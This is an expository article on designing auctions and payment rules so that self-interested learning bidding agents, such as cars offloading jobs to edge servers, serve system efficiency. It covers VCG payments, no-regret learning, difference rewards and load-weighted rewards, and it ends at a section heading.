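# Auction design for self-interested learning agents: aligning private goals with system efficiency when little information is shared

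## Private goals, a shared resource and what it means to align them

Auction design for self-interested learning agents is the study of rules for repeatedly selling a scarce resource to software that bids for people or firms with their own goals. The resource can be computing time, radio bandwidth, advertising space or permits. The operator owns or manages the resource and runs the auction. The users are the people and firms that want a share, and each user's agent is the program that chooses their bids and learns from the results. The rules align private goals with the system's goal if each agent helps put the resource to good use by doing the best it can for its own user.

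A car, for example, may need to run large neural networks or solve hard planning problems that its onboard computer is too weak to handle. It can send the work by radio to an edge server, a computer placed close to the road so that answers come back quickly. *Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Making Decentralized Offloading Decisions* (Tan, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) studies auctions for such servers. In its setting, users want short delays or low energy use, while the operator wants to complete many tasks or spread the load evenly. Users are also reluctant to share information and unlikely to obey a central planner.

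Suppose an edge server has two free slots and four cars each have one job to send. Running the job on the server is worth 10 units of money to the first car's user, 7 to the second, 4 to the third and 2 to the fourth. We call the cars the 10-car, the 7-car, the 4-car and the 2-car. Contention is high because there are four requests for two slots. It would be low with four or more free slots.

An operator who could see the four numbers would give the slots to the 10-car and the 7-car, but only the users' side knows what a job is worth. Asking them does not help much. Chremos and Malikopoulos (2024), in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, point out that a participant may get a better outcome by misreporting. If the slots are free and go to the highest claims, the 2-car's user loses nothing by claiming 100. If winners pay what they bid, users have a reason to bid too low instead.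 The 10-car's user gains nothing by winning at 10 and would do better to bid just above 4, the amount it has to beat.

But its agent does not know that the amount is 4. It may not know how many rivals there are, what their jobs are worth or how they choose their bids. It has to learn these things, or learn to bid well without them, from the results of many rounds. So misstated values, hidden values and the agents' ignorance of the game all make it harder for the operator to reach the obvious allocation.

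### The basic terms, with four cars

A slot is worth 7 to the 7-car's user. If the operator charges 4 for it, the user's utility is value minus payment, 7 − 4 = 3. A car that loses and pays nothing has utility 0. Economists call this form of utility quasilinear, meaning that money counts one for one against value. Without quasilinear utility, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), rules that make honesty best whatever the others do can achieve little.

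Welfare is the sum of all users' values from an allocation, less any real costs. Giving the slots to the cars that value them at 10 and 7 yields a welfare of 17, while giving them to the other two cars yields 6. Payments do not change the total because the operator receives what the users pay, so prices affect welfare only by changing how users bid. At a price of 4 per slot, the winning users keep 6 and 3 and the operator collects 8, for a total of 17. At a price of 6, they keep 4 and 1 and the operator collects 12, for the same total.

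An auction is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if no bidder can gain by bidding anything but its true value. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, writes the condition as an inequality that must hold for every bidder *i*, every true value, every false one and every set of rival bids:

value of the outcome from a true bid − payment after a true bid ≥ value of the outcome from a false bid − payment after a false bid

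Both values in this inequality are bidder *i*'s true values. When *k* identical items are sold to bidders who each want one, the inequality holds if the *k* highest bidders win and each pays the (*k* + 1)th highest bid. With two slots and honest bids, the winners pay 4. If the 4-car's agent bids 8 instead, it wins, but the highest losing bid is now 7 and its utility is 4 − 7 = −3. If the 10-car's agent lowers its bid to 5, it still wins and pays 4. If it bids 3, it loses the slot and the utility of 6 it would have had. Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues (2010) explain in *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* why this works for a single item. The same reasoning applies here, because a bidder chooses between losing and paying nothing, or winning at a price that its own bid does not change. The rule is a special case of VCG payments, which charge each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others.

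An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Honest bids of 10, 7, 4 and 2 form one here. They are not the only one, and the others can be bad. Let the 4-car and the 2-car each bid 20 while the 10-car and the 7-car bid 0. The low-value cars win and pay the third-highest bid, which is 0. The 10-car's agent could break in only by bidding at least 20, and would then pay 20 for a job worth 10. Nobody gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium, with welfare of 6 where 17 was possible. (The ratio between the best welfare and that of the worst equilibrium has a name, the price of anarchy.)

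In a truthful auction, honest bidding is at least as good for an agent as any alternative, whatever its rivals do, but this does not ensure that agents will arrive at honest bids. A person who understands the rules can work out that honesty is safe, while a program that learns from results has to discover this from the outcomes of its bids.

### Agents that learn

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) describe how this usually works. A user, such as an advertiser, tells a software agent what a win is worth, and the agent then bids in a long sequence of auctions. There are now two reports instead of one, the user's value to the agent and the agent's bid to the operator. They warn that an auction that works well for ordinary bidders often does not work well for bidders who use such agents.

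Many of these agents use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning to make decisions in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that keeps an internal state, a summary of what it has observed so far. A policy turns that state into an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state. A reward function scores each action, and the agent adjusts its policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. For the 7-car, the observation might be the last price and the load on the server, the action a bid of 5, and the reward 7 − 4 = 3 after a win at a price of 4. Nobody tells the agent what the right bid was, so it has to try some bids that turn out badly. Since its rivals are learning too, the right bid may shift while it is still searching.

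Regret measures a learner's performance by how much more it would have earned with the best fixed bid in hindsight. For example, the 7-car might bid in four rounds against rivals whose bids vary from round to round.

| Round | Bid to beat | Agent's bid | Agent's utility | Utility from always bidding 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
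| Total | | | 6 | 10 |

No fixed bid earns more than 10 here, so the regret is 10 − 6 = 4, or 1 per round. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the guarantee for a standard one, exponential weights, which picks bids at random but favours those that would have earned well so far. With *k* possible bids, payoffs between 0 and *h*, and *n* rounds, its expected average regret is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*). For 11 possible bids and payoffs up to 10, this bound is about 3.1 after 100 rounds and 0.31 after 10,000. The guarantee holds against any sequence of rival bids, but it assumes the agent can see after each round what every possible bid would have earned.

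Hartline proposes that no regret should play the role for algorithms that rationality has played for people in economic theory. It is a weaker requirement, since a bidder who always gives the best response also has no regret, and simple programs can meet it. By contrast, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player game. But regret is calculated with rivals' past bids held fixed, although rivals that learn might well have responded differently to a different bid. Low regret is also compatible with many patterns of bidding, including some that are far from honest.

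### A fuller server can be worth less

"Good use" of a resource can mean high welfare or resource efficiency, meaning high utilisation, few failed requests and an even load. The two often coincide, but they can diverge when jobs differ in size. For example, suppose the server has 10 units of capacity instead of two equal slots, and the cars' jobs need different amounts of it.

| Job | Value | Capacity needed |
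|---|---|---|
| 10-car | 10 | 4 |
| 7-car | 7 | 3 |
| 4-car | 4 | 6 |
| 2-car | 2 | 4 |

The most valuable set that fits is still the 10-car and the 7-car. It yields 17 and uses 7 units, leaving 3, which is too few for either remaining job. Swapping the 7-car for the 4-car fills the server but yields 14. The 4-car and the 2-car also fill it, and yield 6. An operator who judged the auction by utilisation would rank the best allocation below both of these.

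The allocation that finishes earliest may also differ from the one that maximizes welfare. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, considered a planner who assigns tasks to machines with different owners, where each owner's cost is the time its machine spends working. Suppose one machine needs 1 hour for each of two tasks and another needs 1.5 hours. Giving both tasks to the faster machine minimizes the owners' total cost, at 2 hours of work, and the last task finishes after 2 hours. Splitting the tasks takes 2.5 hours of work but finishes after 1.5 hours. The standard truthful payments lead to the allocation with the least total work. Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the best possible.

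The choice of system goal therefore determines both how much alignment is achievable and how to interpret a reported success. The main improvements that Tan and colleagues list, such as fewer failed requests, less communication and higher utilisation under high contention, are gains in resource efficiency. Welfare may have improved too, but these gains do not establish that it did.

### What "limited information" can mean

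An agent could send the operator very little information, or a complete account of its user's position: the job, the deadline, and the value of every possible slot at every possible delay. If the operator posts a price of 5 and each car answers yes or no, the 10-car and the 7-car say yes and the allocation is perfect, with only one bit sent per car. But the operator has to find the right price first. At a price of 3, three cars want two slots. In Groves and Hart's *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, each firm sends a single demand, worked out from local information only, and the allocator grants demands in full until the resource runs out. If the demands are suitably calculated, output per firm approaches the best that any exchange of information could achieve as the number of firms grows. The firms form a team, however, so the result does not cover firms that would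 rather inflate their demands.

Agents may also receive little information from the operator. At one extreme, *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) assumes an auctioneer who reveals every bid after each round. At the other is bandit feedback, where an agent sees only the result of the action it took. *Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization* (2025) treats both cases for auctions that, like the one for the four cars, charge winners the first rejected bid. If the 7-car bids 3 and is told only that it lost, it cannot tell whether 5 would have been enough.

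Information can also arrive late or be wrong. In the system Tan and colleagues describe, reports on each computing site's load are out of date by the time they reach the unit that admits jobs, so the operator may auction two slots when only one is still free. Bidders can face delays too. *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values* (Heymann and Sakhi, 2026) analyses a bidder whose value for the next win depends on the time since its last one, and who gets only aggregated feedback, at the end of the run.

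Perhaps the hardest case is when users do not know their own values. Parkes and colleagues separate uncertainty about the outside world from a participant's uncertainty about what an outcome is worth to it. Suppose the 7-car's user has never tried the server and believes it is worth 3. An honest bid of 3 loses to the 4-car, welfare is 14 instead of 17, and the user never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. Rules that encourage truthful bidding cannot fix this, because the user's bid is already honest.

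### Hurwicz's question

The underlying problem is how a planner should decide when a good decision depends on information spread among many people (VoxEU, 2007). The economist Leonid Hurwicz posed it in the 1960s, during the debate over whether planned or market economies work better. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) explain in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* that economists had usually taken the economic system as given, whereas work on this problem had to treat it as the unknown.

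In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. An auction fits this definition, with bids as the messages. Early work focused mostly on how much communication and computation a mechanism needs and left incentives aside. Hurwicz addressed them in 1972 by introducing the idea of incentive compatibility. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he also proved that year that in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism that leaves every participant at least as well off as staying out can produce fully efficient outcomes.

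A sale between two people shows how private values on both sides can cause the loss. *Popular information* (2007), the Nobel Prize's account for general readers, gives an example in which a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for a piano, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller asks for too much and the buyer offers too little, so even in the best equilibrium they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The four-car auction avoids this problem because the operator has no private value for an idle slot. The problem would return if the operator had hidden costs of its own.

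Researchers in artificial intelligence took up mechanism design in the early 1990s, and Nisan and Ronen later applied it to the theory of algorithms. They observed that designers of network protocols had assumed every computer would follow its instructions unless it was faulty or malicious. But computers on the Internet have different owners, and each computer is likely to do what benefits its owner. Spare processing power around the world could run other people's jobs, but only if its owners had a reason to allow it. The participants in Nisan and Ronen's model still know their own costs and act rationally on them. Learning AI systems came later, both as participants in mechanisms and as designers of them, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates their arrival to 2023.

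## Payments that make each agent bear its effect on others

In the four-car auction, each winner pays the highest losing bid, 4, which equals the loss that the winner causes the other cars by taking part. Charging agents for the loss they cause also works for resources much more complex than two equal slots.

In the simplest case, a single slot goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Consider the 7-car's agent, for which the slot is worth 7, and let *p* be the highest rival bid. If *p* is below 7, a bid of 7 wins and earns 7 − *p*. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and earns nothing. If *p* is above 7, a bid of 7 loses, and any other bid either also loses or wins at a loss. So no bid does better than 7, and the agent doesn't need to know *p*.

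With *k* slots and one job per car, *p* becomes the *k*th-highest rival bid, and the argument is otherwise the same.

The argument fails once a user wants more than one slot. Suppose the user whose job is worth 10 has a second job worth 6. Honest bids are now 10 and 6 from this user and 7, 4 and 2 from the others. The jobs worth 10 and 7 win, and the highest losing bid is this user's own bid of 6. The user could cut its price from 6 to 4 by not bidding for the second job.

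### The VCG rule

VCG payments keep honest bidding safe even when a user wants several slots. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total of reported values, then charges each agent

payment = best total the others could get without this agent − total the others get now

For the original four cars, with one job each:

| Car | Others' total without it | Others' total now | Payment | Utility |
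|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-car | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 7-car | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4-car | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-car | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

If either winner stayed away, the 4-car would get its slot, so each winner costs the others 4. The losers displace nobody, so they pay nothing.

If the 10-car's user also has the job worth 6, the two winners pay different prices for identical slots. Without this user, the others would get 7 + 4 = 11. They now get 7, so the user pays 4, whatever it bids for the losing job. Without the 7-car, the jobs worth 10 and 6 would both run, so the 7-car pays 16 − 10 = 6.

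The rule also covers items that are worth more together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which one bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. Total value is highest, at 11, when the first bidder gets A and the second gets B. Without the first bidder, the pair would go to the third, and the others would get a total value of 9 instead of 5, so the first bidder pays 4. Without the second bidder, the others would get 9 instead of 6, so the second bidder pays 3. The operator collects 7, less than the 9 that the losing bidder was willing to pay.

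### Why a selfish agent raises welfare

VCG belongs to a larger family, the Groves mechanisms. They use the same allocation rule, but the first term of the payment can be any amount *h* that depends only on the other agents' bids:

payment = *h* − total the others bid for the chosen allocation

Subtracting this from the agent's value gives its utility:

utility = own true value + total the others bid for the chosen allocation − *h*

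The agent cannot influence *h*, so it does best under the allocation that maximizes the sum of the other two terms. The operator picks the allocation with the highest sum of bids. If the agent bids its true value, these two sums are the same, so no false bid can do better. This proves truthfulness without assuming that the rivals are honest.

If they are honest, their bids equal their values and the two terms add up to welfare. That gives the alignment identity, which Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, write out for the VCG choice of *h*:

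utility = welfare − *h*

Any bid change that raises the agent's utility raises welfare by the same amount. In the four-car example, every harmful misreport lowers the agent's utility by as much as it lowers welfare.

| One agent's change from honesty | Winners | Change in welfare | Change in its own utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-car bids 5 | 10-car, 7-car | 0 | 0 |
| 10-car bids 3 | 7-car, 4-car | −6 | −6 |
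| 7-car bids 3 | 10-car, 4-car | −3 | −3 |
| 4-car bids 8 | 10-car, 4-car | −3 | −3 |
| 2-car bids 9 | 10-car, 2-car | −5 | −5 |

The identity fails when rivals misreport. Suppose the 7-car's agent is still experimenting and bids 3, while the 4-car's agent bids 0. The 10-car and the 7-car win, and welfare is 17. If the 4-car's agent then switches to its true value and bids 4, it wins at a price of 3 and gains 1, but welfare falls to 14. The operator records an improvement, because the winning bids now total 14 instead of 13. *On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) makes the general point that Groves payments align an agent with the system when the others report truthfully, and otherwise only guarantee that truthful reporting is the agent's best reply. Learning agents face rivals that misreport in at least their early rounds, and some always do.

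The choice of *h* greatly affects who pays without changing which bid is best. With *h* = 0, each agent receives the others' total value, so its utility equals the full welfare of 17. The operator would pay out 7 + 10 + 17 + 17 = 51 to allocate slots worth 17. The VCG choice of *h* recovers this money and still leaves every honest agent with at least 0, provided nobody's values are negative. Parkes notes that, among efficient mechanisms that users would join voluntarily, VCG raises the most revenue in expectation.

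### The same idea without prices

Researchers in multi-agent learning also arrived at a similar subtraction. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied networks in which a learning agent at each router decides where to send packets. If every router picks the lowest-cost path for its own traffic, all of them can end up worse off. In their road example, six drivers split between two routes each face a cost of 83. After a new link opens that looks like a shortcut, the drivers spread over three overlapping paths and each faces a cost of 92.

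Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" if a change by one agent raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the system's score. Giving every agent the full system score achieves this, but each agent then has trouble telling its own effect from everyone else's. They subtract what the score would have been with the agent's contribution removed:

difference reward = system score − system score without the agent's contribution

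The agent's action does not affect the subtracted term, so when the agent changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as the system score. The proof is the same as for Groves payments, with the subtracted term in place of *h*. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, this is a potential game, in which every agent's gain from a change equals the change in one common function. If there are finitely many actions and agents change one at a time, each only when the change raises its own reward, they eventually stop, though possibly at a point that is only locally best.

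Agents can learn much faster from the difference reward than from the full system score. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents learned which nights to visit a bar that should be neither empty nor crowded. Agents rewarded with the full system score took 1,250 weeks to converge in one version and 6,500 in another, about 5 times and more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In Wolpert and Tumer's routing simulations, shortest-path routers had costs up to 32% higher than routers that learned from difference rewards, even though they had exact load data and the learners had only estimates.

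Garrido-Merchán describes the VCG payment and the difference reward as "the same formula". That holds only if removing the agent means the same thing in both. VCG removes the 10-car and lets the operator reassign its slot, so the car's utility is 17 − 11 = 6. A difference reward that kept everyone else's slot as it was would leave the 10-car's slot empty and give 17 − 7 = 10. In an auction, this version would also reward lying. The 4-car's agent could bid 8, push out the 7-car and score 14 − 10 = 4 instead of 0, because the calculation would hold fixed an allocation that the agent's own bid had changed. The calculation must hold the rivals' bids fixed instead. Wolpert and Tumer deal with the problem in their own setting by removing everything the agent's action affects, which they call its effect set, but they could only approximate that set in the routing simulations.

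The two approaches also differ in what the designer knows and controls. Wolpert and Tumer's designer knows the system score and writes each router's reward. In the auction, the user decides what a win is worth, and the operator, who does not know that value, can only use the payment to correct the user's existing reward. Parkes observes that a designer with full knowledge and full control of rewards has no incentive problem to solve and only needs to help limited agents learn quickly.

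He combined the two by choosing *h* for its effect on learning. His variant of VCG calculates *h* as if the agent had reported an average value instead of being absent. He tested it in a repeated auction of one item, with values drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Each agent reported one of six multiples of its true value, including the true value itself, and favoured multiples that had earned it more. With *h* = 0, which again gives each agent the full system score, agents learned more slowly and allocated the item less efficiently than under ordinary VCG. The variant was slightly ahead of VCG in early rounds with five agents and clearly ahead with three. It also did better in a congestion problem, with four agents and with eight.

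Under the variant, a winner pays at least 0.5, the average value, so an honest agent whose item is worth 0.4 can win and end up 0.1 worse off. Parkes tuned the learning settings separately for each payment rule, and all his agents used one simple learning method. His results show that equally truthful payment rules can differ in how easily agents learn them, but not which rule would work best for more capable agents.

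### Two agents that learn the right charge

An earlier experiment let agents work out the compensation themselves. Parkes and Ungar (1997), in *Learning and Adaption in Multiagent Systems*, simulated two shippers on a small network. One had to move 10 units from A to D, and the other had to move 10 from D to A. Both could use a link whose cost per unit rose with traffic. Left alone, each shipper counted only its own costs and used the link too much.

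They applied the Compensation Mechanism, which the economist Hal Varian proposed in 1994. For shipper 1's flow *x* on the shared link, it works in two stages:

1. Shipper 2 announces *p*₂, the charge per unit that shipper 1 will pay. At the same time, shipper 1 announces *p*₁, the compensation per unit that shipper 2 will receive.
2. Shipper 1 chooses *x*, knowing the charge.

Shipper 1's payoff is its benefit from *x*, minus *p*₂*x*, minus a penalty of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² for announcing a different rate. As in a second-price auction, neither side sets the rate it pays or receives. If shipper 2 loses 3 from one more unit but receives only 2, it wants less traffic and has a reason to raise *p*₂. If it receives 4, it wants more traffic and has a reason to lower *p*₂. In equilibrium, both rates equal the harm one more unit does to shipper 2, and shipper 1 chooses the flow that is best for the two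 together.

To find this equilibrium in a single play, each shipper would have to know the other's preferences, so Parkes and Ungar had the shippers play repeatedly instead. In each round, shipper 1 copied the charge that shipper 2 had announced in the previous round, and shipper 2 adjusted its charge by a small step. Both then chose their best flows. Parkes and Ungar ran the simulation for 30 rounds without the mechanism, then switched it on. Traffic on the shared link reached the system optimum about 20 rounds later, and both shippers ended up with lower costs than before.

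This is early evidence that simple adaptive agents can reach an efficient outcome without telling each other their preferences. But it comes from one tiny network with two shippers who knew how every link was priced. They followed a fixed adjustment rule and could calculate their best flows, rather than learning by trial and error as a reinforcement learner does. Parkes and Ungar rely on Varian for a proof that the rule converges.

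They also point out that a cleverer agent could exploit the copying. Shipper 2 knows that shipper 1 will copy its last announcement, so it can raise the charge now to receive more compensation in the next round. The mechanism gives neither side a reason to misreport in a single play, but copying creates a reason when play is repeated.

### When the best allocation is hard to compute

The proof of truthfulness relied on the operator choosing the best allocation. According to *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026), computing VCG payments for *N* participants requires solving *N* + 1 optimization problems, one with everyone present and one without each participant in turn. Sorting four bids is easy, but choosing among many jobs of different sizes can be slow, so an operator may settle for a quick approximation.

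That can destroy truthfulness. Suppose a server has 10 units of capacity and fills it by taking the highest bids first.

| Job | Value | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

With honest bids, the operator accepts A and has no room left. Welfare is 10, although B and C together would yield 13. If B's agent bids 11, the operator accepts B, skips A and accepts C. If the operator uses the same shortcut to work out the total without B, the VCG formula charges B's agent 10 − 6 = 4, and the agent earns 3 by lying. Welfare also rises by 3, so the agent's interests are still aligned with it. But the agent now has to predict what the operator's algorithm will do, which depends on bids the agent cannot see.

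A payment rule can sometimes be designed to work with approximate solutions. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies agents who contribute data to train a shared model. Finding the best set of contributions is computationally hard, which rules out using VCG directly. The paper proposes paying each agent for what it contributes, up to a constant. This rule remains truthful with approximate solutions, but the planner has to fund the payments.

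VCG also asks agents for a lot of information, since the operator needs each user's value for every outcome it might choose.

### Where the money goes

The four-car auction leaves the operator with 8. If the operator owns the server, this is ordinary revenue. If the four users own it jointly, they may want the money back, but returning it can give their agents a reason to bid dishonestly. If the users split the money equally and all bids are honest, each gets a refund of 2. If the 4-car's agent bids 6 instead, it still loses, but the winners now pay 6 each and every refund rises to 3, so the agent gains 1 by lying. A refund keeps honest bidding in the recipient's interest only if it does not depend on the recipient's own bid, and such refunds generally do not add up to the money collected.

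When the resource has a private owner, the operator can run a deficit instead. Say a parked car has a spare slot that its owner could use for a job worth 4, and the 7-car's user wants to buy the slot. VCG charges the buyer 4, the value the owner gives up, and pays the owner 7, the value the buyer gains. The operator loses 3, which is as much as the trade adds to welfare.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism for trade between two parties with private values can be efficient, balance its budget and leave both parties willing to take part (recounted in Ghoroghi, 2026, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*). The theorem applies when either party might value the good more. If the owner's value were certain to be below 5 and the buyer's above it, a fixed price of 5 would meet all three conditions.

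The theorem applies to the piano sale described earlier. Trading at the midpoint balanced the budget but lost some worthwhile trades. VCG would recover all of them, but would require an average subsidy of 1/6 per pair. The subsidy is a transfer, so it does not itself reduce welfare, but someone has to fund it. For negotiations over energy retrofits of buildings, Ghoroghi proposes treating public subsidy as part of the mechanism and asking how little would be enough.

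### Sharing without payments

Some operators cannot charge agents for resources. *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an employer that shares computing time among its staff. In the paper, agents report how much they value several divisible resources and how much of each they can use. The operator wants to maximize Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities. This favours more even allocations than maximizing the sum would, because the product falls to zero if any agent gets nothing.

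Proportional fairness, which maximizes the product of the agents' reported utilities, gives agents a reason to lie. In one example with two agents and two resources, an agent gained up to 17% by understating its interest in one resource. An older rule, partial allocation, removes this incentive by withholding resources. It first calculates the proportionally fair shares. Each agent then keeps a fraction of its share, equal to the product of the others' utilities when it is present divided by their product when it is absent. This works like VCG, except that agents lose resources instead of paying money. If two equal agents each want all of one server, each has a fair share of one half. Each agent's presence halves the other's utility, so each keeps half of its share, and half the server sits idle. The rule guarantees every agent at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its fair share.

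Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network to find a compromise. It divides each resource among the real agents and one artificial agent, whose share the operator discards. Training maximizes Nash welfare while limiting the average amount an agent could gain by lying when the others are honest. The results for two agents and two resources were:

| Rule | Nash welfare | Average gain from the best lie | Share of resources allocated |
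|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 0.080 | 0.0037 | 56.6% |
| Partial allocation | 0.022 | 0 | 26.2% |
| Trained network | 0.072 | 0.0004 | 55.0% |

Even proportional fairness left resources unallocated here, because agents often did not want them. The network reduced Nash welfare by about a tenth and the gain from lying by almost nine-tenths. With 40 to 60 agents, it cut that gain by 88–96%, and agents kept on average over 82% of the utility they would have had under proportional fairness. It performed almost as well when the training data came from agents who had lied to exploit proportional fairness.

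The limit on lying is an average over simulated cases, so a particular agent may still profit from lying in a particular round, and an agent that learns over many rounds has time to look for such opportunities.

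## Adding waiting costs and system load to the bidder's reward

VCG payments determine how much an agent should bid. A car with a job due in half a second also has to decide when to bid, because it can send the job now or wait, hoping the system will be less busy. Tan and colleagues designed an auction for cars in 2022 in which agents make both decisions and each agent's reward depends partly on the load on the system.

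In each round, every car with a job to send can submit a bid to a roadside admission unit. Each bid includes a price, the type of job, its deadline and an estimate of the capacity it needs. The unit runs a separate second-price auction for each type of job, such as motion planning or image segmentation. Winners pay the highest losing bid, or nothing if nobody loses. The unit then distributes the winning jobs across the computing sites. A losing car can bid again a limited number of times before its deadline. A car can also back off and bid later. After the round, each car learns whether it won, the price and how busy the system is.

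### Building the reward

The starting point is the usual second-price payoff: value *v* minus price *p* for a winner, and 0 for a loser. Tan and colleagues add a penalty *c* for bidding and losing, a payoff *q* for backing off, and a term for the load on the system:

reward after a win = *v* − *p* + *W* × (1 − utilisation)

reward after a loss = −*c* + *W* × (1 − utilisation)

reward for backing off = *q* + *W* × (1 − utilisation)

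Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, and the constant *W* sets its weight in the agent's reward. According to Tan (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Decision-Making*, the penalty represents the overhead of a failed bid, such as extra radio traffic or energy use. Suppose *c* = 2, *q* = −0.2, *W* = 1, the price is 4 and utilisation is 80%. The 7-car's agent then gets 3.2 for winning, −1.8 for losing and 0 for backing off.

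The 2022 paper calls *q* a cost but adds it to the reward, so *q* must be negative. If it were positive, waiting would bring a higher reward than taking a free slot, and no car would ever send a job to an idle server. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Bid Long-Term* (Tan, Khalili and Karl, 2022), describes *q* as a negative payoff. A later version, in *Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Khalili and Karl, 2024), subtracts a positive cost instead, which has the same effect. This cost is 1 divided by the time left before the deadline, so it is 0.1 with ten time steps left and 0.5 with two.

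The 2022 formula also subtracts *v* from the winner's reward when the price is 0, so a car that takes a free slot receives only the load term. This makes the job's value irrelevant to the choice between joining and waiting, which is reasonable if the job will eventually get a slot.

However, the adjustment can make waiting for a busy round more rewarding than taking a free slot. A car with a value of 7 gets nothing for a free slot in a quiet round but 3 for winning at a price of 4 in a busy one, so an agent that plans ahead would accept a waiting cost of 0.2 to reach the busy round. Tan's thesis and the 2024 paper leave the adjustment out of the reward. For low contention, the thesis reaches the same joining rule by crediting *v* to a waiting car as well.

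### When there is room for every job

In low contention every bid wins at a price of 0, so the size of the bid doesn't matter. The agent only has to decide whether to join. Joining avoids the waiting cost but adds the job's share of capacity to the load:

gain from joining = −*q* − *W* × (share of capacity the job uses)

With *q* = −0.2 and a job that uses a tenth of capacity, the gain is 0.2 − 0.1*W*. The agent joins only if *W* is below 2. At *W* = 1 it gains 0.1 by joining, and at *W* = 3 it would lose 0.1. (If the formula kept the 7-car's value of 7, the gain would be 7.2 − 0.1*W*, and the load term would make no difference until *W* reached 72.)

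Tan and colleagues prove that this is a potential game. The common function, or potential, is

potential = sum of *q* over all waiting cars + *W* × (1 − utilisation)

Suppose one car switches from waiting to joining while the others don't change. Its *q* drops out of the sum and its job adds to utilisation, so the potential changes by −*q* − *W* × (the job's share). The car's own reward changes by the same amount, which proves that this is a potential game. The game is also finite, so cars that switch one at a time, each to raise its own reward, must eventually reach an equilibrium.

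The formula implies that the equilibrium is a global maximum of the potential, although Tan and colleagues describe it only as a local one. A car's gain from joining doesn't depend on what the others do, so each car has one best choice, apart from ties, and together these choices maximize the potential. This holds as long as the extra jobs don't fill the server and turn low contention into high.

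### Counting the load once or *n* times

The outcome with the highest potential does not necessarily have the highest total reward. For example, suppose there are five cars, each with *q* = −0.2 and a job that needs a tenth of capacity, and *W* = 1.

| Choice | Utilisation | Potential | Sum of the five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wait | 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| One joins | 10% | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| All join | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

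Every car gains by joining, so all five join in equilibrium. This maximizes the potential but gives the lowest total reward in the table. The potential and the total reward are highest at different outcomes because the potential includes the load term once, while the total includes it five times, once in each car's reward.

Which column to use depends on what the load term represents. If it represents one system goal, such as the operator's energy bill, the load should count once and the equilibrium is optimal. If a busy server harms every user separately, for example by slowing everyone's answers, then each extra job lowers the five users' combined reward by 0.5, but the agent that sends it considers only its own 0.1. Joining then benefits the group only when *W* is below 0.4, yet each agent joins whenever *W* is below 2.

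Tan and colleagues describe *W* as the weight on a system goal, which fits the first reading. But their 2022 long-run objective sums the rewards of all the cars, each including the load term, so that term appears *n* times.

The load term also gives an agent no lasting reason to move a job to a quieter time. A job that needs a tenth of capacity raises utilisation by ten percentage points whenever it runs. Waiting one round avoids a penalty of 0.1*W* now but adds the same penalty in the next round, so the agent ends up 0.2 worse off over the two rounds. An agent that looks only one round ahead may still wait, but this only delays the penalty.

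A penalty that rises faster than the load would give the agent a reason to move the job to a quieter time. If the penalty were *W* times the square of utilisation, a job that took the server from 70% to 80% would add 0.15*W*, while one that took it from 20% to 30% would add 0.05*W*. At *W* = 3, moving the job from the busy time to the quiet one would reduce the penalty by 0.3, which is more than the waiting cost of 0.2. The potential-game proof would still hold, since the penalty would still be the same for every car.

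The 2024 paper reverses the sign of the load term. Its system goal is high utilisation, so agents earn more when the server is busier. The weight on load therefore works like a subsidy for using capacity, rather than a price on it as in the 2022 design. An agent that joins a server with free slots earns 0.2 plus a bonus, whatever the weight.

### When slots are scarce

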